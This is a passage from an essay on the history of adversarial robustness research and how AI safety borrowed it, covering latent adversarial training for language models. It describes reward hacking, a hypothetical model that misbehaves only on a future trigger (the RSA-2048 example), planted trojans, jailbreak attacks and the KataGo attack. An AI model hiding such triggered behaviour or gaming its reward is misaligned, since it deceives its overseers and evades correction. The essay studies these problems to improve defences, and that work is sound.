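Robust networks also became more accurate on unaltered images, but so did ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same design and finds that the robust ones are 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unaltered images. The difference was 7.9 points for Mądry and colleagues, so the gap may have narrowed, but it remains.

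### How far larger networks could go

The network in the last row comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why nobody had solved the problem even for CIFAR-10, and whether more computing power would be enough. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. With synthetic images of perfect quality, it has the form

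L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is a loss that combines errors on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. For synthetic images of lower quality, Bartoldson and colleagues made B and E larger.

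The formula indicated that the previous best network was too large for the number of images used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more images, and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their largest network reached 73.7%. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million different synthetic images, about 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's own training set.

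The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the record network. A prediction so far beyond the data could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the formula's constants. But the prediction suggests that researchers cannot solve the problem just by enlarging existing networks.

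### Images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why the formula predicted any remaining error at all. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, counting the few that it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be

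(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%

This is very close to the level at which the formula predicted that networks would stop improving.

Some of the errors occurred because CIFAR-10 images are small and sometimes hard to recognize, but each person did at least 21% worse on the altered images than on the originals. The team also had GPT-4, a large language model that can classify images, label the altered versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and some clearly showed an object of the wrong class.

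A robust network ignores many of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary one, so an attack has to alter something that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gaziv and others that images designed to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people. Sharif and colleagues had fooled people with changes about three times the usual budget. That left open whether smaller changes could fool people, and apparently they sometimes can.

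That is a serious problem for the benchmark, because a network that agrees with people about such an image is marked wrong. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and their estimate of people's score rose to 96.5%.

The evidence is limited. All three people belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted the network, so the study did not test how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them. An attack on another network might make different images invalid, so removing these 727 would not permanently fix the test set. The agreement between the formula and the human score may be partly a coincidence, since the formula's result is an extrapolation and the human score depends on three people. But even a few hundred invalid images would mean 100% is the wrong target.

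### A crisis, according to Carlini

In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared the field's progress with that of image generation and cryptography. Image generators had improved enormously since 2014 and could now produce a photograph of a corgi in sunglasses riding a bicycle through Times Square, while adversarial examples from 2013 and 2022 looked much the same. Cryptographers had needed less than six years to arrive at AES, an encryption standard he called basically perfect, but after more than six years his own field was still publishing defences that were "broken by undergrads".

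The comparison with cryptography is somewhat unfair. A cipher's designer can choose any function that scrambles a message well, and its users share a secret key, whereas a classifier has to reproduce human judgements about pictures, and in a white-box attack nothing about it is secret from the attacker. But the comparison does show why security researchers were disappointed. Users of AES can expect it to survive the next paper about it, and for years nobody could expect that of a typical defence against adversarial examples.

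Carlini thought the field had made some progress. He said researchers had become very good at evaluating defences correctly when they tried hard, and that certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that surprised him most. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet images within an L2 radius of 0.5. In work he was about to publish, Carlini compared six years of networks specially trained for robustness with a single diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Diffusion models are well suited to randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an image.

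Progress on certified defences accumulates more reliably than progress on other defences, because no later attack can lower a certified accuracy if the proof is correct. Researchers can also improve the classifier or the noise removal without needing a new theorem.

Carlini then questioned the purpose of this progress. He showed images altered by an L2 distance of 75, 150 times the radius of 0.5, and asked, "Who even is the adversary here?" He had listed three possible aims for the field: general robustness, worst-case robustness and robustness against practical attacks. He thought researchers still had a chance with the third. His example was a 2019 defence of his own that checks a user's series of images for signs of an attack, although he admitted he did not believe it worked. He wanted to see more attacks and defences on practical systems.

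### Anomalies or ordinary failures

For Kuhn, an ordinary failure counts against the person who tried to solve the puzzle, while an anomaly may eventually count against the paradigm. In 2020, Carlini treated the broken defences as ordinary failures and gave three causes:

- Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for people without experience in security.
- Each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, and there were too few qualified reviewers.
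- Designers had little reason to attack their own work thoroughly, because a defence that they had broken themselves would be unpublishable.

Carlini also complained that reviewers rejected sound defences with modest aims and favoured papers claiming high accuracy under every threat model, which were nearly always wrong. None of this is an objection to the norm ball, and he wrote that he still believed in the research direction.

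The evidence largely supports him. Years of stronger attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of adversarial training, the field's main model solution, by less than two points. The defences that failed worst used other methods. RobustBench's early leaderboard lists four with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, including one that restricted the network's internal representations and one that trained them to form clusters. Two of the four had appeared at major conferences. The number of broken defences therefore does not show that the problem was misconceived or insoluble.

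It does show that the field resembled normal science less than its shared formula suggests. In Kuhn's account, the rules of a puzzle allow specialists to recognise a solution, but reviewers in this field repeatedly accepted solutions that did not work. Gilmer and colleagues attributed this partly to unclear rules about who moves first. A program that detects images produced by existing attacks can succeed if attackers must choose their method before the defender responds, but it fails if they can study the detector first. Some researchers never specified which order they assumed. Standard attacks and the leaderboard later made failed defences much easier to recognise.

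The invalid images are a better candidate for an anomaly. The field had long assumed that changing the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 leaves its correct label the same. Researchers found clear evidence against this only after they used the field's own methods to build much more robust networks. Similarly, eighteenth-century chemists began to worry about metals gaining weight when heated only once they routinely weighed them.

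Bartoldson and colleagues blamed this on the L-infinity attack, which they called flawed, rather than on the designers of defences. They proposed attacks that produce only images that still fit their original labels. A person or a trusted program would then have to judge whether each altered image still fits its label, and researchers had adopted the norm ball largely to avoid that judgement.

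## How AI safety borrowed the problem, and what that shows about local paradigms

Safety researchers took up adversarial examples years before anyone found invalid images within the usual CIFAR-10 budget. They wrote a lot about rare, severe failures but surprisingly little about norm balls.

### What safety researchers asked for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of practical research problems, discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking, which happens when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Some goals are too abstract to state as a formula, so a neural network has to learn to recognise when the robot has met them. That network may give far too high a reward to some unusual input, and training then pushes the robot towards such inputs. The paper suggests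 adversarial training as one remedy but warns that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking. Its discussion of this remedy involves no outside attacker and sets no limit on how far an input may change.

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a broader worry, that a powerful system could do irreversible damage the first time it fails, so good average performance is not enough. He was less concerned about honest mistakes than about a system using its abilities to do harm. He wanted a model that never produces an output a capable overseer would call catastrophic, and he considered adversarial training, formal verification and tools for looking inside a model as ways to get one. His examples of adversarial training and verification came from research on norm-bounded attacks, including the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. But verification needs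 a precise statement of what the model must not do, which the norm-bounded problem includes and nobody could write for "catastrophic".

Evan Hubinger developed Christiano's version of adversarial training in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He first considered how little ordinary testing can show. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably for n training steps, every step carries the same unknown chance of failure, and all values of that chance seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is then

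m / (n + m + 1)

After a million acceptable steps, the risk is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million.

A model that behaves well only until training ends is harder to deal with. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No adversary can put the factors into a training input now, but someone may publish them one day.

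Christiano's answer was to let the adversary describe a situation without producing an actual input. Such a description, which he called a pseudo-input, might be "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, an overseer estimates

risk ≈ (probability that the situation arises in use) × (probability that the model then behaves unacceptably)

and training penalises the model for the riskiest description the adversary can find. If the situation has a 1% chance of arising and the model would misbehave in it 90% of the time, the risk is 0.9%. Nobody can run the model on an input that does not exist yet, so the overseer has to look inside the model to estimate the second probability. Hubinger considered this kind of transparency the core problem.

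A norm ball makes the adversary's search easier by keeping it near a known image, while pseudo-inputs do so by removing the need to find an input. Pseudo-inputs also extend the search to situations unlike anything in the training data.

Other researchers stayed closer to ordinary adversarial training. DeepMind (2019) described adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to find and remove bugs that standard tests miss. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the safety organisation Redwood Research trained a classifier to filter out text in which someone gets injured. People using software tools searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained the classifier on what they found. The team did not need a norm ball, because people could judge directly whether a passage described an injury.

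In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) noted that research on adversaries largely focused on the norm-bounded problem, and advised against relying too heavily on any one simplification. They suggested studying visible attacks, attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance, and attackers who can only submit inputs. They also wanted defences that compare images from several cameras or keep changing after deployment. But they still recommended better adversarial training and certification, so they wanted to widen the problem while keeping the existing tools.

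By 2023, some safety researchers saw little reason to do more work on norm balls. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the nonprofit FAR.AI, calls norm-bounded changes "a limited threat model" and image classification a poor proxy for the most powerful future systems. It adds that machine-learning researchers had already studied adversarial robustness extensively and made only modest progress.

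FAR.AI worried mainly about helper systems, models that help train or check another model, such as a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. Training rewards the chatbot for whatever raises its score, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. FAR.AI subjectively guessed that there was a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never happen. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

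### The worry without the formula

FAR.AI's own evidence came from the board game Go. Its researchers trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. A later attack won 76% of the time even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the roughly 2,000 it needs to be strongly superhuman.

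This problem is as precise as the norm-bounded one, but its limits come from the rules of Go. The table compares it with the norm-bounded problem and two problems that safety researchers described.

| Problem | What searches for a failure | What it may vary | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded images | An attack program | Pixel values, by up to ε | Any wrong label |
| Learned rewards | The system in training | Its own behaviour | A high reward for something the designers did not want |
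| Relaxed adversarial training | A second model | Descriptions of situations | Behaviour an overseer would call unacceptable |
| Go | An opposing program | Any legal move | A lost game |

In every row, something searches for a failure that average performance does not reveal, but only the top row involves a norm. Adversarial examples in images were good evidence for taking such failures seriously. Safety researchers mostly borrowed this evidence, along with adversarial training and the habit of asking about the worst case. They could have worried about the same failures even if nobody had defined a norm ball.

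The two rows about learned rewards and relaxed adversarial training also lack the exactness that made the norm-bounded problem easy to share. Researchers have to judge whether the designers wanted something, or whether an overseer would call it unacceptable, and they can disagree. The Go result shows that a problem can be exact without a norm ball, although few activities outside games have a complete set of rules.

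### Language models have no obvious ball

Many researchers in the field then moved from image classifiers to large language models. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2026) argues that this made their problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

They describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient for general robustness, much as Mangal and colleagues do. The shared rules also let teams that used the same images, norm and budget compare their results directly.

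The paper explains why language models have no equivalent. The right answer for an image classifier depends on the image, so an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has achieved nothing. Researchers therefore had to limit the change, and they used the ball to approximate "still the same picture". A language model's developer wants it never to give certain harmful answers, whatever the user types, so the attacker has no original input to serve as the centre of a ball.

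| | Norm-bounded image problem | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change an image by up to ε | Submit almost any text, and in some studies retrain the model |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | Harmful text, in the opinion of a person or another model |
| Strongest attacks | Automated searches with gradients | Often the work of human experts |
| Cost of a defence | Lower accuracy on a fixed test set | Less useful answers across an open-ended range of tasks |
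| Model under test | Usually published and unchanging | Often private, with updates that outsiders cannot see |

Researchers commonly use one language model to judge whether another's answer is harmful, and this judge is a particular weakness. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful texts. A model can also look safe by refusing every request. An image classifier cannot improve its accuracy by refusing, because a refusal does not count as a correct label.

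Rando and colleagues found similar difficulties in six areas, including making models forget dangerous knowledge and protecting them against tampered training data. They conclude that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They recommend that each paper make clear whether it aims to expose a real security weakness or to advance scientific understanding. A vague problem can be acceptable in a paper that exposes a weakness if the harm is obvious. They prefer narrow, formal problems, like the norm-bounded one, for work that aims to advance understanding.

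One opposing view is that the field has finally taken up the right problem. Researchers could have restricted the problem for language models, for example by limiting how much of a sentence the attacker may change, but they mostly chose to study attackers with no such limit. This is a good reply to the complaint that the new problems are messy, since Gilmer and colleagues had asked for realistic attackers in 2018. It does not solve the problem of measurement, because a more realistic problem is of little use if nobody can tell whether solutions to it are improving.

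Another view is that language models might be easier to defend because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs, not produce the right answer to every input. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, and an attacker can sometimes obtain it through a series of harmless-looking questions. A third view is that companies can reduce the risk enough by surrounding a model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but object that it keeps outsiders from testing the system properly.

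Some researchers believe the field is already making progress, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but most models still produce harmful text under the strongest ones. They also doubt whether anyone can measure the improvement reliably.

They argue for narrow problems on the grounds that if researchers cannot solve a carefully defined problem, there is little hope for the vaguer and broader one. This is plausible if the narrow problem is an easier part of the broad one, but defenders of a real system have options that the norm-bounded problem rules out, such as banning a user or retraining the model after an attack. A company might therefore make a language model reasonably safe in practice even if robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed below 80%. The argument is stronger for the failures that worried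 Christiano, where the first mistake may be irreversible and retraining would come too late.

### Norm balls around internal activations

Work on language models still uses the norm ball, but applies it inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. An attacker cannot move a word slightly toward another word, so projected gradient descent does not work directly on text. But activations can change by any amount, so the method works on them much as it does on pixels.

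Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divided a model into the layers before a chosen point, f, and the layers after it, g. They then used the min-max formula with the change moved inside:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε

As in the version for images, θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and yᵢ for the desired output, but δᵢ changes the activations f(xᵢ) instead of the input xᵢ.

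Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models from failures that developers had not foreseen. They state explicitly that they are not defending against anyone who can alter activations. Many different inputs may trigger the same harmful behaviour through similar activations, so changing the activations might bring out the behaviour even if nobody knows an input that does. Some of the altered activations could never come from a real input. Hubinger's pseudo-inputs have a similar advantage, since they also let the adversary expose a failure without first finding an input that causes it.

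Their clearest result came from an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They planted trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in it, then compared training on altered pixels with training on altered activations. They tested both methods on 18 attacks from an expanded version of Kang and colleagues' collection, none of which had appeared in training. They plotted accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under these attacks and measured the area under the curve of best combinations. Training on activations improved this area by 68% more than training on pixels. The advantage was also 68% for removing trojans triggered by a patch of pixels, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features. On a text classifier, it was about 1% for both attacks and trojans.

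In the same experiment, training on norm-bounded changes to pixels made most of the networks less robust to the 18 other attacks. Kang and colleagues had found that such training could help. Casper and colleagues saw no contradiction, since some of their own runs also improved, but their result suggests that the benefits of training on pixel changes carry over to other attacks even less reliably. Training on activations can fail too. With some settings, both methods made a language model more susceptible to a trojan.

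In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for changes that pushed the model towards a particular harmful answer, rather than away from the desired one as Casper and colleagues had done. They then trained the model to refuse despite those changes. They altered four layers at once, each with its own L2 limit, and tested the trained models with six kinds of attack that work through ordinary text. The table gives the results for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

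| Version of the model | Average success of the six attacks | Success of the best attack | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Trained to refuse harmful requests | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| Same, with altered embeddings and activations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

Embeddings are the numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The last row combines changes to embeddings and to later activations, so the table does not show how much each contributed. No attack in the test used either kind of change, so the improvement did carry over from a norm ball to something outside it. The score on the knowledge test fell by about 2.5 points. On an older model, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a leading method that trained on attacks written as text. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to get harmful answers from the Llama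 3 version by hand.

Later researchers have treated the method as a standard tool. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses it with an L2 limit of 6.0, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) with a limit of 2.0. These limits are not comparable, because they apply to different models and layers, and neither represents anything that an attacker can do or a person can see. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several and keeping those that worked well, as engineers choose many other training settings. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses bounded changes to activations, with no attacker involved, to make a model's answers less sensitive to a question's wording.

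The meaning of the distance had changed twice. For malware in PDF files, it measured how many keywords an attacker had to add. For images, it approximated what a person would fail to notice. For activations, it only controls how hard the training is. Researchers were applying an exemplar to a new problem without a rule to justify the fit, as Kuhn had described. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives a practical reason for the move: searching through activations avoids the computation needed to search for attacks made of tokens.

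Some theory now connects the ball with attacks outside it. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper bound on a model's error when an attacker alters its input, and the bound falls as the radius used to perturb embeddings in training grows. The proof covers a greatly simplified model, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. But the theorem gives researchers a prediction to test on real models. Nobody had a comparable theorem predicting that training on pixel changes would protect a network against rotations.

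Other evidence suggests that the norm ball covers only part of the problem. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that improves on embedding-only training by adding some attacks made of real tokens. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the min-max formula as the template for training on text, and credits it with strengthening models against the types of attack used in training.

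Rando and colleagues list training on activations among several defences that lack principled foundations. In the image problem, the ball used for training also defined the test, so researchers could certify a result or rank it on a leaderboard. Language-model researchers still train models with a ball, now one of activations, but they can't use it as a common measure of success. Nobody knows which harmful requests produce activations inside the ball, so a guarantee about it establishes nothing definite about text.

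### Three readings of the case

An optimist could see this history as evidence that parts of AI safety can do cumulative research before the field agrees on its foundations. The best scores on CIFAR-10 rose substantially, and researchers extended certificates to ImageNet and learned to test defences properly. FAR.AI complained in 2023 that nobody had worked out how robustness improves with the size of a model and its training set, and Bartoldson and colleagues published a formula for this on CIFAR-10 the following year. Sheshadri and colleagues built on Casper and colleagues, who had built on the formula of Mądry and colleagues. Salvatore and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a warm-up for alignment.

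The problem with this reading is that progress on the score differed from progress on safety. FAR.AI asked for a formula to compare how robustness and ability grow in powerful, general systems. A formula for small photographs does little to help with that comparison. The lessons about testing also spread slowly. Rando and colleagues report that the original tests of several language-model defences overstated their robustness, as early tests of image defences had.

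A sceptic could reply that AI safety contributed little more than a label. Machine-learning researchers posed the problem, and their successors published mostly at machine-learning and security conferences. The safety researchers of 2016 to 2019 cited this as existing work. Their own problems concerned rewards, overseers and situations that nobody could yet produce, and the norm ball did not help solve them. On this view, the episode shows how machine learning produces puzzles, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether safety research can produce them too.

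This reading fits the documents better than the optimistic one, at least up to about 2021, but it assumes a sharper boundary between the fields than there was. Carlini helped write both the guidelines for testing defences and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Kuhn also held that a paradigm belongs first to a group of practitioners, so who uses the exemplar, and for what, matters more than who invented it. Several of the researchers who worked with Sheshadri came from MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. They used the min-max formula to remove trojans and dangerous knowledge from language models, which are safety problems by most definitions. By 2024, some safety researchers had adopted the exemplar as their own.

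A third interpretation is that researchers settled on one definition of the problem too early. Mądry and colleagues used the L-infinity ball only as an approximation, yet it became the standard. Researchers could then improve their scores for years without asking whether the ball was the right set of perturbations. If they had waited, or kept several versions of the problem in use, they might have asked sooner and spent their effort differently.

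Without a fixed form of the problem, researchers working on language models study realistic attackers but cannot agree on how to compare their results. Fixing the form of the image problem also helped to expose its faults, because someone had to train a strong network before anyone could discover that it fails on rotations or that attacks on it sometimes change what people see. Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason to begin early, which is that mistakes in solutions take time to find. They cite Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, whose flaw went unnoticed for years after publication.

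Keeping the ball as the main measure after its faults were known caused more trouble than choosing it in 2014 or 2017. By the end of 2019, published results had shown that robustness inside the ball could come with less robustness to shifts, and that training with a larger budget could make a network more vulnerable to other attacks. A leaderboard launched in 2020 still ranked networks mainly by accuracy inside one ball. Adding a column for held-out attacks to every ranking would have taken little effort.

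### Whether the paradigm cut researchers off

Kuhn remarked that a paradigm can insulate a community from important problems, and that is part of what happened here. The min-max formula does not cover a spammer who composes a new image, so research on small changes to images was almost irrelevant to a common real attack. Few of the security papers in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample estimated the cost of an attack, although attackers and companies both have to consider it.

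This community described its neglected problems in detail, whereas Kuhn's remark suggests a community that cannot see them. Goodfellow, Mądry and Carlini had all helped to build the standard methods and understood them well enough to know their weaknesses.

Their criticism changed researchers' knowledge more than their practice. In 2024, Dai and colleagues still described research on defences as concentrating on one bounded type of attack at a time. Individual researchers had good reasons to stay with the norm ball even if the critics were right. It had free software, agreed baselines and reviewers who knew how to read the results, while anyone writing about a new threat had to justify its rules before reporting results. The insulation came more from these incentives than from ignorance, so good arguments alone were unlikely to end it.

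When attention moved to language models, many of the same researchers took up the problem of harmful text, even though it is a poor puzzle by Kuhn's standards, with no agreed test for a solution and no assurance that one exists. Public use of chatbots had made the problem hard to ignore. This suggests that researchers stayed with the norm-bounded problem only while nothing more pressing competed with it. It also suggests that a community can leave a paradigm for an important problem and then miss its old means of measuring progress, as Rando and colleagues did.

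### Checks for a local paradigm in safety research

Researchers in other parts of AI safety are likely to adopt simplified problems too, because the real ones are often impossible to measure. The history of the norm ball suggests some checks they could make while a problem is still in use:

- Say what each limit stands for. Biggio and colleagues let their attacker only add keywords because removing them could corrupt a PDF. Gilmer and colleagues found no comparable reason for limiting attackers to invisible changes.
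- Report results on cases that nobody trained for, next to the main score. Such a column would have exposed the pattern in Kang and colleagues' tests, where the average against other attacks eventually fell while the main score rose.
- Look at how the best solution works. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues relied on a threshold that suited only the L-infinity ball.
- Have other people try to break a result before building on it. Most of the defences that Carlini and his co-workers broke in 2020 had survived attacks designed by their own authors.
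- Check the answer key again as systems improve. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found would have mattered little when networks failed on most of the test set.
- Decide in advance what result would count against the problem itself. Goodfellow and his co-authors hoped that a solution would generalise, but the field set no date or score at which failure to generalise would lead it to change the rules.

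The last check is the hardest to apply, because the people best placed to apply it have usually built their careers on the problem. A funder or conference could help by asking for the stopping condition when it first supports the work. That condition should concern the connection between the simplified problem and the real one. The speed of progress on the score is a poor basis for deciding whether to stop or continue, since a problem can be both hard and relevant.

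Training on altered activations is new enough for these checks to be useful. Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. both tested their models on attacks they had not used in training, and Sheshadri et al. also released their models so that others could attack them. Neither group claimed that the limit on activation changes describes an attacker. But nobody has said how large or lasting the gains on new attacks would have to be for the method to count as a solution to the failures that safety researchers fear. If researchers start to rank models by the size of the activation change they can withstand, they will recreate the old leaderboard with an even less meaningful measure of distance.
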